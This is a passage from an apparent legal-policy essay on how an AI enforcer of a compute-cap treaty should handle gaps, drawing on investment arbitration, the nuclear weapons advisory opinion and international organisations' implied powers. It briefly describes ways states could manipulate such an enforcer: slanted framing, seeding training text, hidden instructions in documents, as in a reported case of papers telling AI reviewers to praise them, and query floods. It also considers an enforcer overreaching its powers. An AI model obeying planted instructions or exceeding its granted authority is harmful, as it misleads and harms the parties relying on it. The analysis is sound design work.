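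Treating silence as permission also protects consent, because a state that refused a term during the talks knows that the enforcer will not impose it afterwards. This makes signing safer, since a government can tell from the text the most it is giving up. Under a prohibitive default, it also gives up everything the drafters failed to list, and under a purposive one, whatever the enforcer later derives from the preamble. A cautious government might refuse to sign under either of those defaults.

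The rule is also predictable. Two honest enforcers with the same text and sources are more likely to agree that no term covers an act than on what a missing term would be, so companies can plan investments around the answer. B knows when it signs that A will use every gap, so it can ask for broader wording or more in return. B also remains free to respond to a merger with an embargo on computer chips.

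Some of these advantages are lost when states can search a treaty for gaps automatically. Predictability helps A plan evasions as much as investments. B can demand more in return only for gaps it can foresee, and the state that leads in a technology usually foresees more of them. Being able to amend the treaty later helps somewhat if the harm is slow. The naval powers could still stop building cruisers when they closed that gap after eight years, but B could not recall a merged model after eight days.

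Whether signing is safe also depends on which state is signing. If silence means permission, A, which wants to merge models, is bound only by the written terms. But B accepts a cap on its own training in exchange for A's, and if A can replace large training runs with mergers, B has given up something and received little for it. A government in B's position that could find this gap in the draft would have its own reason to refuse to sign.

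## How would states exploit an enforcer that fills gaps from purpose?

A purposive default removes much of the reward for finding loopholes, because the enforcer can extend the cap to merging even though no term mentions it. States would instead try to influence what the enforcer reads before it supplies a term. Suppose State B wants a ban on merging and sees that State A will never accept one. B drops the demand so that A will sign, but during the talks it gets a few purposes that would support a ban into the preamble. After signing, B builds a record of statements and practice that treat merging as restricted. It then challenges a merger that almost anyone would call an evasion, wins, and cites the result in harder cases.

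The best evidence on such moves comes from investment arbitration, in which foreign investors sue states before panels of arbitrators. The analogy is loose, since investors pursue their own claims rather than a government's plan. But the arbitrators had to decide what follows when a treaty leaves a matter out, and they explained their decisions at length in writing.

### A clause that borrows from other treaties

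The *IIA Issues Note* (2024) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, counted 2,608 investment agreements in force. Many contain a most-favoured-nation clause, which generally guarantees investors the best treatment that the host state offers to investors from any third country (*Plama v. Bulgaria and the scope of investment treaty MFN clauses*, 2005), so an investor can claim advantages that the host promised to others. Most of these clauses don't specify whether those advantages include a better procedure for suing the host.

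In 1997, Emilio Maffezini, an Argentine who had invested in a chemicals business in Spain, brought an arbitration claim against Spain. The treaty between Argentina and Spain required an investor to give the local courts eighteen months before going to arbitration, and Maffezini had not gone to court. Spain's treaty with Chile required only six months of negotiation. Maffezini argued that Argentine investors should get the same terms, because the most-favoured-nation clause in their treaty covered "all matters subject to this Agreement". Spain replied that the clause covered only the substance of an investor's treatment, not procedure.

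The arbitrators sat under the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. In ICSID's *Decision of the Tribunal on Objections to Jurisdiction* (2000), they held that without the clause they would have had no power to hear the case. They reasoned from the purpose of investment treaties that arbitration was so important to protecting investors that a clause on investors' treatment could cover it. Maffezini's claim went ahead, and according to IISD's *Maffezini v. Spain* (2018), the tribunal later found Spain liable.

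The arbitrators also set limits, which were not in the treaty either, to prevent "disruptive treaty-shopping". An investor could not use the clause to avoid a duty to exhaust local remedies, undo a final choice between courts and arbitration, switch to a different arbitration system or change a detailed one such as the system in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA).

Five years later another ICSID tribunal refused to follow the Maffezini decision. Plama, a Cypriot company that had bought a Bulgarian refinery, relied on a 1987 treaty that allowed arbitration only over the amount of compensation for expropriation, but wanted to use the much wider arbitration clause in Bulgaria's treaty with Finland. The tribunal held that a state's consent to arbitration must be clear, and that a most-favoured-nation clause imports another treaty's procedure only if it "leaves no doubt" that the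 parties intended this. The arbitrators had asked Plama's lawyer where the limits in the Maffezini decision came from, and he had answered, "They just made it up." Plama's clause was narrower than Maffezini's, but the tribunals differed more in what they presumed from an omission. The Maffezini tribunal read it generously, while the Plama tribunal required express words. Later tribunals have split over the same presumption.

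### How the moves work

The eighteen-month rule was a compromise between Argentina, which had wanted investors to exhaust local remedies first, and Spain, which had wanted direct access to arbitration. The arbitrators called the rule an "obvious compromise" but set it aside because they did not consider it a fundamental matter of public policy. Spain, now the defendant, therefore faced the direct arbitration it had failed to secure in negotiations. Nobody planned that outcome, but it weakens the safeguard of requiring an enforcer to search the negotiating record before it proposes a term, because these arbitrators knew the history and undid the concession anyway.

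Bulgaria and Cyprus tried and failed in 1998 to renegotiate their rules on disputes. The arbitrators in the Plama case inferred that neither government thought the existing clause already covered the matter, and this counted against the investor. A calculating state will learn from the case not to propose terms it expects the enforcer to supply. If B never proposes a ban on merging, for example, A has no refusal to cite, and the silence looks accidental.

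A state can win useful wording more easily in a preamble than in the operative clauses, because preambles impose no duties and negotiators guard them less closely. That wording can matter a good deal later. In *SGS v Philippines* (2004), arbitrators cited a preamble about creating favourable conditions for investments as a reason to resolve uncertainties in the investor's favour. Plama relied on nearly identical words and lost, because its tribunal thought them too general to show what the parties intended about arbitration. In the compute treaty, B might propose a preamble about slowing powerful systems "by whatever technical means they arise". A may accept this, since the cap stays the same. If A is alert, it will insist on adding "while preserving the freedom of research", and the enforcer will have to choose between two aims that the parties never ranked.

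States can produce practice almost as easily. The Maffezini arbitrators examined Spain's other treaties and listed 21 that let investors go to arbitration after an attempt at settlement. By the dates they gave, Spain had signed 17 of these after its treaty with Argentina, and Argentina was a party to none of them. Spain was not trying to influence a tribunal, but a government that knew an enforcer would read its later treaties could sign some to influence it. B could sign agreements with friendly states under which merged models count towards a cap, and have its ministers describe this as the normal rule. If the enforcer treated A's silence as acceptance, as the International Court did with Saint Lucia's in the right-to-strike opinion, A would have to monitor and answer every statement. The Plama tribunal's approach is a better model, because it gave Bulgaria's later treaties little weight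 compared with what Bulgaria and Cyprus had done with each other.

The order of cases matters too. The Plama arbitrators called the eighteen-month rule "nonsensical from a practical point of view" and sympathised with colleagues who had found a way around it. But they worried about later cases, and complained that the tribunal in *Siemens v Argentina* (2004) had repeated the Maffezini principle and examined its exceptions only briefly. B could exploit the same tendency by first challenging a merger of two halves of what was obviously one oversized model. If it won, it could then cite the ruling against a hospital that merges two small diagnostic models.

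### How other states defend themselves

The most common defence is a carve-out, a clause that excludes a subject from another clause. In 2003 a delegation to the talks on a free trade area of the Americas proposed recording that the agreement's most-favoured-nation article "does not encompass" dispute settlement, and named the Maffezini case as the reason. The later trade agreement between Canada and the European Union puts the exclusion in the treaty itself. In the text that Lewik reproduces, "treatment" excludes procedures for investment disputes in other treaties, and substantive duties in other treaties do not count as treatment by themselves. By contrast, even before Maffezini brought his claim, Britain had a model clause that expressly extended most-favoured-nation treatment to arbitration.

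States soon redrafted much more than this clause. UNCTAD (2019) found that, of the 29 investment treaties concluded in 2018, 19 contained general exceptions and 28 omitted the "umbrella clause", which lets an investor treat a state's breach of its other commitments as a breach of the treaty. *UN Trade and Development Rolls Out Most Significant Upgrade to IIA Content* (UNCTAD, 2025) reports that UNCTAD's database of more than 2,800 agreements now tracks a wider range of exclusions from most-favoured-nation clauses.

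The new wording probably did not change outcomes. Wolfgang Alschner, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, analysed over 3,300 treaties and the first awards under the newer ones for a book published in 2022. He concluded that tribunals read the new treaties much as they had read the old, as he summarises in IISD's *An interview with Wolfgang Alschner on Investment Arbitration and State-Driven Reform*. They ignored or weakened exceptions, preferred old precedents to new clarifications, and used most-favoured-nation clauses to bring back protections that states had deliberately dropped.

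The leading example in Wolters Kluwer's *From a Backlash Against Investment Arbitration to a Backlash by Investment Arbitrators?* is *Eco Oro v Colombia* (2021). Colombia had withdrawn part of a Canadian company's mining concession to protect a mountain wetland, and its treaty with Canada had a general exception for public policy. A majority of the arbitrators held that the exception permitted such measures but did not excuse Colombia from paying compensation. Canada and Colombia had both argued that it did.

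Alschner's evidence is limited, as he acknowledges that investors seldom sue under the new treaties, so there are few awards. He also found that many of the new clauses, including general exceptions, predate the surge in claims, so states were not redrafting only in reaction to arbitrators. And a general exception leaves more room for argument than a specific exclusion like the one in the Canada–EU agreement, which may well hold. His explanation is still worrying for AI enforcement. He blames the mass of old treaties and the case law built on them, and a language model would have learned from the same material. In the hidden-clause experiments, models did worst where the parties had departed from the usual term, as they do in a carve-out.

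States that don't trust redrafting have other defences. A party to a large treaty can make a reservation against a reading it fears, if it can guess that reading when it joins. A state can also stay out, as Brazil did when it signed more than a dozen investment treaties in the 1990s and ratified none, partly because its congress disliked letting investors sue the state. Or it can leave. In 2011 arbitrators used the most-favoured-nation clause in India's treaty with Australia to borrow a guarantee of effective legal remedies from India's treaty with Kuwait, and held India liable for delays in its courts. India's model treaty of 2015 has no such clause, and its government soon gave notice to end dozens of older treaties. The United States similarly accused the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body of adding obligations by filling gaps, and blocked appointments until the body could no longer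 hear appeals.

Exit is a slow remedy for a state acting alone, because "sunset clauses" can keep investment protection and arbitration in force for up to 25 years after a treaty ends. Most of the states that ended a treaty by consent cancelled its sunset clause at the same time, which a state leaving on its own cannot do. Among agreements that ended without a replacement, UNCTAD (2026) found that 52 per cent ended by consent and 43 per cent by one side's decision. States had ended at least 585 investment agreements by 2023, about 70 per cent of them within a decade. But many were between members of the European Union, whose court had ruled against arbitration under such agreements, so the total is a poor measure of discontent with gap-filling.

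### What changes when the reader is an AI

Investment tribunals decide separately, and one that thinks an earlier reading is wrong can refuse to follow it, as the Plama tribunal did. This makes rulings inconsistent, but it limits the damage from a bad one and gives governments time to redraft. A single enforcer that applied many treaties would adopt a new reading in all of them at once. Separate enforcers might not disagree much either, since the models in *Generative Gap Filling* mostly gave the same answers. With uniform readings, A would at least learn the rule quickly and could stop planning around it, but an easy first case would also be far more valuable to B.

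Whoever brings a case also describes it, so two states could present the same facts as different questions. B would ask whether combining two models defeats the treaty's aim of slowing powerful systems, while A would ask whether a state may combine models it trained lawfully when the treaty limits only training runs. Research on how much wording affects models' judgements has used domestic law and contracts, so it applies to treaties only by analogy. Jonathan Choi, whom Arbel and Hoffman quote, concluded that models' legal judgements are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model".

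Rewording changes the answers most on contested questions, and gaps in a new kind of treaty will mostly be contested. No interested government wrote Choi's rewordings, and a state that chooses its wording to get a particular answer should be better at shifting the result. The designers can set the form of the question in advance, but someone must still supply the facts. One precaution is to let each state describe the case and have the enforcer act only if both descriptions lead to the same result.

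Governments can also try to influence the model through what it reads. A judge reads mainly what the parties submit, but a language model learns from a vast amount of text in training, where how often a claim appears may matter more than who made it. B could publish commentaries, model laws and translations that all assume a cap on training extends to merging, so that the next version of the model learns from them. Such material would be hard to tell apart from honest scholarship. A cruder method is to hide instructions in a document that the enforcer will read. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that some academics had hidden text in their papers telling AI reviewers to praise them. Software can remove hidden text fairly easily, but it has no comparable way to discount publications that one government has paid for.

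### What the moves do to the error rate

In the comparison of defaults, each wrong decision left the parties jointly 15 worse off. Take 100 gap cases with the harmful share q at 0.3, so that 30 are harmful and 70 harmless. Suppose that an enforcer nobody has tried to influence gets a fifth of each kind wrong. The table gives invented results for different degrees of success by each state:

| Who influences the enforcer | Harmful cases wrongly allowed | Harmless cases wrongly blocked | Error rate e | Expected loss per gap |
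|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 14 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| B, moderately | 3 | 27 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| B, strongly | 3 | 35 | 0.38 | 5.7 |
| B, in every case | 0 | 70 | 0.70 | 10.5 |
| A, in harmful cases only | 30 | 14 | 0.44 | 6.6 |
| A, in every case | 30 | 0 | 0.30 | 4.5 |

With q at 0.3, a permissive default loses 4.5 per gap, so filling gaps from purpose loses its advantage once e passes 0.3. B's moves make the enforcer more likely to block, which corrects a few wrongful permissions but adds more wrongful blocks, because most cases are harmless. B reaches the threshold by getting 13 more of the 70 harmless cases blocked, fewer than one in five. If B wins every argument, the enforcer blocks in every gap, as a prohibitive default would. A can make the enforcer permissive by winning every argument, but does more damage by concentrating on the harmful mergers, because the enforcer then still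 blocks some harmless ones by mistake.

The comparison favors a permissive default because it holds q, the harmful share, fixed. When A's search for loopholes doubled q to 0.6, the loss under that default rose to 9 per gap. A purposive enforcer that kept q at 0.3 by discouraging this search would lose less than 9 per gap as long as its error rate stayed below 0.6. The choice of default therefore depends partly on whether A is better at finding loopholes than B is at influencing the enforcer, and nobody has measured either skill.

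### Can the parties correct the enforcer together?

Defenders of a purposive default can reply that the parties keep control, because they can correct a reading they dislike by issuing a joint interpretation, an agreed statement of what the treaty means. NAFTA made such statements binding on tribunals. In 2001, after some arbitrators had read its guarantee of "fair and equitable treatment" broadly, the three governments declared that it required no more than customary international law did. One tribunal wrote that, if it had to choose, it would call this declaration an amendment rather than an interpretation, but it applied the declaration anyway. Later tribunals generally accepted it.

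The Eco Oro arbitrators rejected a reading that Canada and Colombia shared, but the two governments had offered it in submissions, which a tribunal may reject, and not as a binding interpretation. The case therefore doesn't show that a tribunal can ignore a binding one. Software might be easier to correct than arbitrators because its designers can rank joint interpretations above every other source and it has no professional reputation tied to its earlier rulings, but the model that made those rulings would still have to interpret the correction.

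The reply is weak because a joint interpretation needs both parties' agreement. In investment arbitration, the claimant is a private company and each government expects to be a defendant sooner or later, so both governments want to restrain the arbitrators. A and B are opponents, and if B has persuaded the enforcer that the cap covers merging, it has no reason to sign a statement that the cap doesn't. B can veto the correction, just as A can veto amendments under a permissive default. Joint interpretations would remove errors that hurt both states, such as a block on safety tests that each wants to run, but not those that B worked to produce.

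The treaty could shift that veto by making any term the enforcer supplies lapse after a year unless both states confirm it. B would then benefit from its preamble and record of practice for a year at most. But A would refuse to confirm correct readings just as readily as it would refuse wrong ones, so over time the enforcer would no longer fill gaps from purpose in any lasting way. It would block the disputed conduct for a year and then permit it.

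## Can the enforcer decline to decide?

A permissive enforcer rewards the state that finds gaps, and a purposive one rewards the state that influences what it reads. An enforcer might avoid both problems by reporting that the treaty has no answer and leaving the matter to the two governments. When a court does this, it pronounces a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear", and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it may. An enforcer that controls conduct has a further difficulty, because it can't abstain as a court can.

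### May a court find that there is no law?

A court pronounces a *non liquet* when it has the power to decide a case but declines only because the law has no rule on the matter or an unclear one. Courts also decline cases for reasons unrelated to gaps, such as a lack of jurisdiction or a party's serious procedural mistake.

In 1958 the British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht argued that international law forbids judges to decline to decide a case. He didn't deny that treaties and custom have gaps, but he thought custom or a general principle of law gave judges a duty to fill them. Quane points out that this view is opposed to the *Lotus* principle, although both would always give a judge an answer. Under the *Lotus* principle the judge allows an act that no rule prohibits, whereas Lauterpacht's judge has to work out a rule, which may restrict the act.

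Julius Stone replied a year later that the record showed only that judges may decide such cases, not that they must. The Belgian jurist Salmon, in *Quelques observations sur les lacunes du droit international public*, considered this reply conclusive. About thirty national legal systems forbid judges to refuse a case because the law is silent, but international courts work without a legislature and can seldom compel the parties to appear. Salmon conceded that no international tribunal seemed ever to have pronounced a *non liquet*, though on Stone's argument that may show only that judges preferred to decide.

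Another argument against *non liquet* is procedural. If a claimant can't point to a rule, the claim fails, so the court has still decided the case. Salmon objected that this assumes its own conclusion, that the judge must rule on the merits. A court that dismissed B's complaint about merging would be ruling that A had committed no breach, whereas a court that pronounced a *non liquet* would make no finding about A.

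Whether there is a gap also depends on what one expects the law to contain. Salmon observed that the number 25 is missing from a list that runs from 1 to 50 only because somebody has fixed what the list should contain. Nobody has fixed the contents of international law so exactly, and it may contain an answer to a question between states A and B but not between A and C. Salmon also counted some conflicts of rules as gaps. In a puzzle from 1926, the Dutch army conscripts a man who is both American and Dutch. Each government can cite a rule, but there is no rule for choosing between the two.

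Judges have occasionally wanted to decline to decide. Max Huber, who broke the tie in the *Lotus* case, dissented in a later case about minority schools in Upper Silesia because he thought the treaty neither required nor excluded either side's reading. According to Salmon, Huber believed a *non liquet* was the only acceptable outcome.

### The nuclear weapons opinion

The International Court of Justice came closest to a *non liquet* in 1996, after the UN General Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". According to the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the judges agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorises these weapons, and held by eleven votes to three that no rule comprehensively prohibits them.

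The missing authorisation made no difference, because states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them. The International Court of Justice looked for a prohibition first in treaties. Older bans on poison and gas didn't apply, since the parties had never treated them as covering nuclear weapons. Treaties on possessing, testing and deploying nuclear weapons pointed towards a future ban but did not amount to one. Custom was no clearer. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some governments took this as evidence that states felt legally bound not to. Others replied that circumstances that might justify using one had never arisen. General Assembly resolutions had called the weapons illegal, but many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained.

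The judges then turned to humanitarian law, the rules that protect people in war. Its drafters had not addressed nuclear weapons, but the judges refused to infer anything from that omission and held that the rules apply to all weapons, past, present and future. They found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the duties to spare civilians and avoid unnecessary suffering, but could not be certain that every use would be unlawful. They also considered a state's right to survive and the policy of deterrence, which many governments had followed for decades.

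The Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not conclude whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and President Bedjaoui's casting vote carried the finding. All fourteen wrote separately, as *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* (1997) notes. The seven opponents had very different reasons. Judges Koroma and Weeramantry, for example, thought any use unlawful, while Vice-President Schwebel thought some uses lawful and Judge Oda thought the Court shouldn't have answered the question.

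### Did the opinion leave states free?

Judge Guillaume wrote, in a passage reproduced in *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization*, that if the law offers no guidance, "States remain free to act as they intend." Bedjaoui (1996), in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, disagreed. He wrote that the *Lotus* judges had given a green light because they found no red one, but that his own Court did "not feel able to give a signal either way". In his view, an old rule no longer applied and its successor did not yet exist, but no state could treat this uncertainty as permission to act.

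Judge Shahabuddeen went further, arguing that sovereignty presupposes a world of coexisting states, so it can't include a right to destroy them all, even if no rule prohibits it. This argument is strong for acts that would end civilisation, but it settles little about smaller harms.

In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, Higgins (1996) called the finding a clear *non liquet*, which she said had no place in the Court's jurisprudence. She argued that by not deciding, the judges left open the possibility that using nuclear weapons in breach of humanitarian law could be lawful, which even the nuclear powers had not claimed. When two rules seem to conflict, such as the ban on force and the right of self-defence, she thought a judge's job was to decide which prevails. Koroma added that the finding let the states most inclined to use the weapons judge for themselves whether they could.

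*Declaration of Judge Vereshchetin* defends the majority. It argues that the Court has no actual dispute to resolve in an advisory case, so it should report any gap it finds and not legislate. This defence doesn't help an enforcer, which always has an actual request in front of it.

Scholars also disagree about how the Court reasoned. *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization* presents the Court as looking for prohibitions, as its predecessor had, whereas Handeyside thinks it broke with the *Lotus* principle. Bedjaoui seems right about the opinion's legal meaning, since it authorises nothing. But Koroma was right about its practical effect, because a nuclear power in extreme danger will act on its own view of the law, and the Court had not told it that view was wrong.

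### Why a gate cannot abstain

The Court controlled no weapons, so its refusal to answer left every state with the same arsenal and arguments as before. A court's refusal can still favour someone, as in 1950, when it meant that three governments did not have to face an arbitration commission. But the judges in such cases neither carry out nor prevent the disputed conduct.

An AI enforcer may have more control. Suppose State A's computers can't run a job until the enforcer approves it. A asks to merge several models. The enforcer finds no answer in the treaty and refers the question to the governments of A and B, who take a month to reply. Merging needs little computation, so the job might take two hours. If the enforcer lets it run, A will have the merged model, and as many copies as it wants, long before the governments reply. If the enforcer stops it, the merge is blocked for the month,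 as B wanted, and A's computers stay idle.

For an enforcer that gates conduct, declining to decide is not a separate default. While a question is open, the enforcer either permits the conduct or blocks it, and if the governments never reply, it goes on doing so for good. It works like a barrier, which is always up or down, rather than a traffic light, which, to borrow Bedjaoui's comparison, can go dark and leave drivers to judge for themselves. Choosing at random would only mix the permissive and prohibitive defaults. The enforcer can, however, put an end date on the default it applies.

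This argument doesn't cover every AI enforcer. A monitor can report that it found no answer and change nothing, because it has no power over A's computers. An enforcer that only sanctions can withhold a penalty and leave both states as they were. The argument does cover a treaty-following agent, because it must either carry out its instruction or not.

The enforcer can stay neutral about the law by letting the merger proceed and recording that it found neither a prohibition nor a right. But that record affects only what the states can argue later, so designers still have to choose what happens in the meantime.

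Three designs remain: a temporary hold with a deadline, permission with notice to the other state, and a hold only for acts that can't be undone. The abuses described here are predictions based on the parties' incentives.

### A hold with a deadline

Under a hold, the enforcer blocks the merger until a joint body of officials answers. B gains from every day of delay, so it has reason to contest everything and reply slowly. A deadline limits the delay, but the treaty must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without an answer.

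If the merger is allowed once the hold expires, A can stall by refusing to appoint its members to the body, then merge its models after a month. If the merger is prohibited once the hold expires, B can block it permanently by refusing to appoint its own members. The real default is therefore the rule for a missed deadline, and the party that rule favours has no reason to let the body decide.

One remedy is to make the outcome depend on who failed to take part. The hold would end if B didn't appoint its members on time and continue if A didn't. Software can easily check whether a state met a filing deadline, but not whether members who do turn up are disagreeing honestly or obstructing. A body with equal numbers from each side may also tie, so it needs an extra member, whom an outsider must be able to appoint if the states can't agree.

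The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule for human decision-makers. When one party demands a surprise inspection of another, the treaty's executive council can stop it by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, so members who want to prevent it gain nothing by keeping the council from deciding.

Floods of queries are harder to deal with, and a language model can write 200 plausible ones in an afternoon. Suppose the joint body can answer ten queries a month, and A submits 200 merger plans but cares about only one. If the officials choose cases at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of reaching that plan. If holds lapse into permission, the plan has a 95 per cent chance of going through unreviewed. If holds lapse into prohibition, B can challenge 200 of A's routine jobs and keep 190 of them blocked.

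A quota could place the burden on whoever floods the enforcer with questions. Each state might have up to five open questions at a time. Beyond that, A's requests would stay on hold without their deadlines starting to run, and B's challenges would not delay anything. The quota would have to count queries from companies as well as governments, or each state would file through its companies. It would also disadvantage a state with many honest projects.

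### Permission with notice

The enforcer could instead let the merger go ahead and tell B at once. Delay would then benefit A, which could keep using the merged model while the officials talk, so A would have a strong incentive to prolong the talks or stay away from them. This is still better for B than a permissive default without notice, because B can protest, prepare its defences or stop selling A computer chips.

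That works for slow conduct, such as building a data centre, which B can contest long before A finishes. It works badly for a merger that takes two hours. B could ask for a month's notice, but requiring A to wait out the month would amount to a hold.

A could bury the important notice among hundreds of trivial ones or describe the merger so vaguely that B misses its significance. A standard form with fields for the size of each model and the computation used to make it would help. But a more detailed form would reveal more about A's methods, and B could raise doubts just to extract further detail. The treaty should also provide that failing to answer a notice doesn't count as accepting the act it describes. Otherwise, B would have to object to every notice.

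### Holding only what cannot be undone

Neither design suits every act, and the difference between them is largest when the act is irreversible. In the earlier example, a wrong decision left the parties jointly 15 worse off for each year it lasted, and a merger that nobody could recall cost them 150 over ten years. Let three gap cases in ten be harmful, and assume that the officials answer correctly after one month. A hold then costs a month's benefit in each harmless case, and notice costs a month's harm in each harmful one, unless the harm is permanent:

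| Kind of act | Expected loss per gap with a hold | Expected loss per gap with notice |
|---|---|---|
| A can undo it after the answer | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Nobody can undo it | 0.9 | 45 |

For reversible acts, the enforcer faces the same choice between permission and prohibition, but with less at stake. For irreversible acts, a month's hold is better whenever more than about one case in 120 is harmful. This favours holding irreversible acts and letting the rest proceed with notice. A then gains from delay when it can undo the act, since it can proceed in the meantime, while B gains when A can't undo the act and has to wait.

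The two states would disagree about what counts as reversible. A would call a merger reversible because it can delete the model. B would answer that A can copy the model first, and that deletion doesn't erase what A's engineers have learned. If lasting knowledge were enough to make an action irreversible, almost all research would be irreversible and B could delay any of it.

The enforcer can avoid part of this dispute by delaying only one step. It could let A merge the models on monitored machines and test the result, but block any copying of the parameters to other machines until the officials answer. A would lose little if the merger turned out to be allowed, and B wouldn't face copies that nobody can recall. A might respond by dividing an irreversible act into steps that each look harmless, so the enforcer would have to assess what the steps achieve together.

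The parties could list the irreversible steps in advance, but the list would have gaps too, and the enforcer would again have to allow or block a step that nobody had listed. With the losses assumed here, wrongly holding a step for a month is the less harmful mistake. That changes if waiting does permanent harm, as it would for vaccine research in an epidemic. For such cases, the treaty needs a much shorter deadline and a rule that the step is permitted if the officials miss it.

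## What may the enforcer do when the treaty is silent about its own powers?

Any rule for holding an act, even for a month, assumes that the enforcer has the authority to hold it, and the treaty may not say whether it does. If the compute treaty doesn't mention merging, it may be unclear both whether State A may merge its models and whether the enforcer may inspect A's data centre to find out if it has. A programmer who treated silence as permission in both cases would leave A free to merge and the enforcer free to search A's premises.

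When a treaty is silent, international law presumes that states are free to act, but an institution that states create has only the powers they give it, expressly or by implication. The agents described in *Treaty-Following AI* mostly avoid this problem because an agent needs no power over others to refuse to act. An enforcer that inspects, blocks or penalises others needs that power.

The leading cases are about organisations with human staff, so they apply to software by analogy. An AI enforcer might be a tool of a joint commission set up by A and B, in which case the powers in question would be the commission's.

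### The power to claim compensation

In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring an international claim against a government responsible for injuring one of its agents. The UN Charter didn't address this. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court wrote that a state has all the rights and duties international law recognises, whereas an organisation's rights and duties "must depend upon its purposes and functions".

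In its 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion, the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself. The court reasoned that the UN could not do its work if fifty-eight foreign ministries had to act together every time.

Claiming compensation for the victim was harder to justify, because states normally claim on behalf of their own nationals. The judges reasoned that the UN has to send people to dangerous places, where their home states may be unable or unwilling to protect them. An agent who had to rely on a home state might also lose the independence that the Charter requires. The judges therefore concluded that the UN itself had to be able to claim for its agents. Their test was whether the Charter conferred the power "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

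Four of the fifteen judges dissented on this point. Judge Hackworth would have implied a power only where it was needed to exercise an express one, and he saw no such need here. He had a good argument, because the majority had already held that the UN could recover any reasonable compensation it had paid to the victim. A separate claim for the victim's own loss was useful, but the UN's work probably did not depend on it.

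The power was also mild. It let the UN protest, ask for an inquiry, negotiate, and go to a tribunal if the other side had consented to one. It did not let the UN seize anything or punish anyone.

### The question the WHO could not ask

In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court held, by eleven votes to three, that it could not answer, because a UN agency may only ask about matters within the scope of its activities and the WHO's question fell outside them.

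The last of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution is "to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization", which is the highest possible level of health for everyone. That could cover almost anything. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But it reasoned that those effects would be the same whether or not using the weapons was lawful, so the WHO didn't need to know the law to do its work.

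The WHO's assembly had argued that no health service could cope with a nuclear attack, which left prevention as the only remedy. The judges answered that the WHO could take only preventive steps within its functions. They said that arms control belonged to other parts of the UN, and that there would be little point in having specialised agencies if an effect on health were enough to give the WHO authority.

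They based this on the principle of speciality, which limits an organisation's powers according to the common interests that states entrust to it. They accepted that organisations also have implied powers, but found that the WHO's constitution did not necessarily imply this one. A properly conducted vote in the WHO's assembly could not give the organisation that power, and a single contested resolution was not an established practice.

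The two opinions are consistent. In both, the judges asked what work the organisation could not do without the disputed power. In 1949 they thought the UN's missions would suffer, and in 1996 they found nothing that the WHO would be unable to do.

The principle of speciality can also favour the institution. The judges quoted an older ruling that the commission managing the Danube could exercise its functions "to their full extent" unless its statute restricted them. So once states have granted a function, silence about its limits tends to leave the institution free to exercise it fully. If the compute treaty lets the enforcer read computing records but doesn't specify which ones or how far back, B can argue that the enforcer may read them all.

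### Inspecting, cutting off and penalising

Suppose the treaty requires the enforcer to "verify that neither state exceeds the cap", gives it access to computing records, and mentions no other powers. The 1949 and 1996 opinions then suggest these answers:

| Power | Can the enforcer verify the cap without it? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask A to explain missing records | Hardly | Implied |
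| Inspect a data centre | Yes, if the records are reliable | Not implied, unless A consents |
| Cut A off from a shared computing service | Yes | Not implied |
| Impose a penalty | Yes | Not implied |

Inspection is the hardest power to decide. If A can falsify its records, the enforcer can't verify anything without seeing the machines, so the power to inspect seems essential. But the *Lotus* judges held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it, and it would be strange if two states could avoid that restriction by acting through software. Inspection also differs from the UN's claim, which the UN could bring without entering anyone's territory. A's promise to accept verification might count as permission to enter, but A would certainly deny it.

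The case for letting the enforcer cut off a service or impose a penalty is weaker. The 1949 opinion rested partly on the difficulty of getting 58 governments to act together. Only two governments are involved here, and once the enforcer has reported a breach, B can protest or stop selling computer chips to A.

The enforcer's implied powers depend largely on the verb that states its duty. If the treaty required it to "ensure" that neither state exceeded the cap, a report would not be enough, and a power to block oversized runs would probably be implied. A penalty would still be hard to justify, because blocking the run already enforces the cap. Negotiators who want the enforcer to have wider powers should name them, since the WHO's general clause about "all necessary action" did not widen its powers.

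Someone must also apply the test. In 1996 the judges repeated that each organ of an institution must determine its own jurisdiction "in the first place at least", subject to later review. The WHO's request waited almost three years for that review. The delay did little damage because the WHO had only asked a question. But if an enforcer wrongly concludes that it may cut off A's computing, A's hospitals and banks may lose their services the same day, before any review.

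### How an agent should read incomplete authority

Private law has long dealt with people who act for others on incomplete instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) applies the common law of agency to AI. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which website, which customers or what kinds of deal, so the agent has to use discretion.

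Under the American rules that Kolt describes, an agent may do what is "necessary or incidental" to the objectives of its principal, the person it acts for. The agent must interpret its instructions as a reasonable person would, and must sometimes ask for clarification. It may not exploit gaps in the instructions to benefit itself or a third party unless the principal consents. Kolt also discusses training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principal wants so that they ask more often, though too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating.

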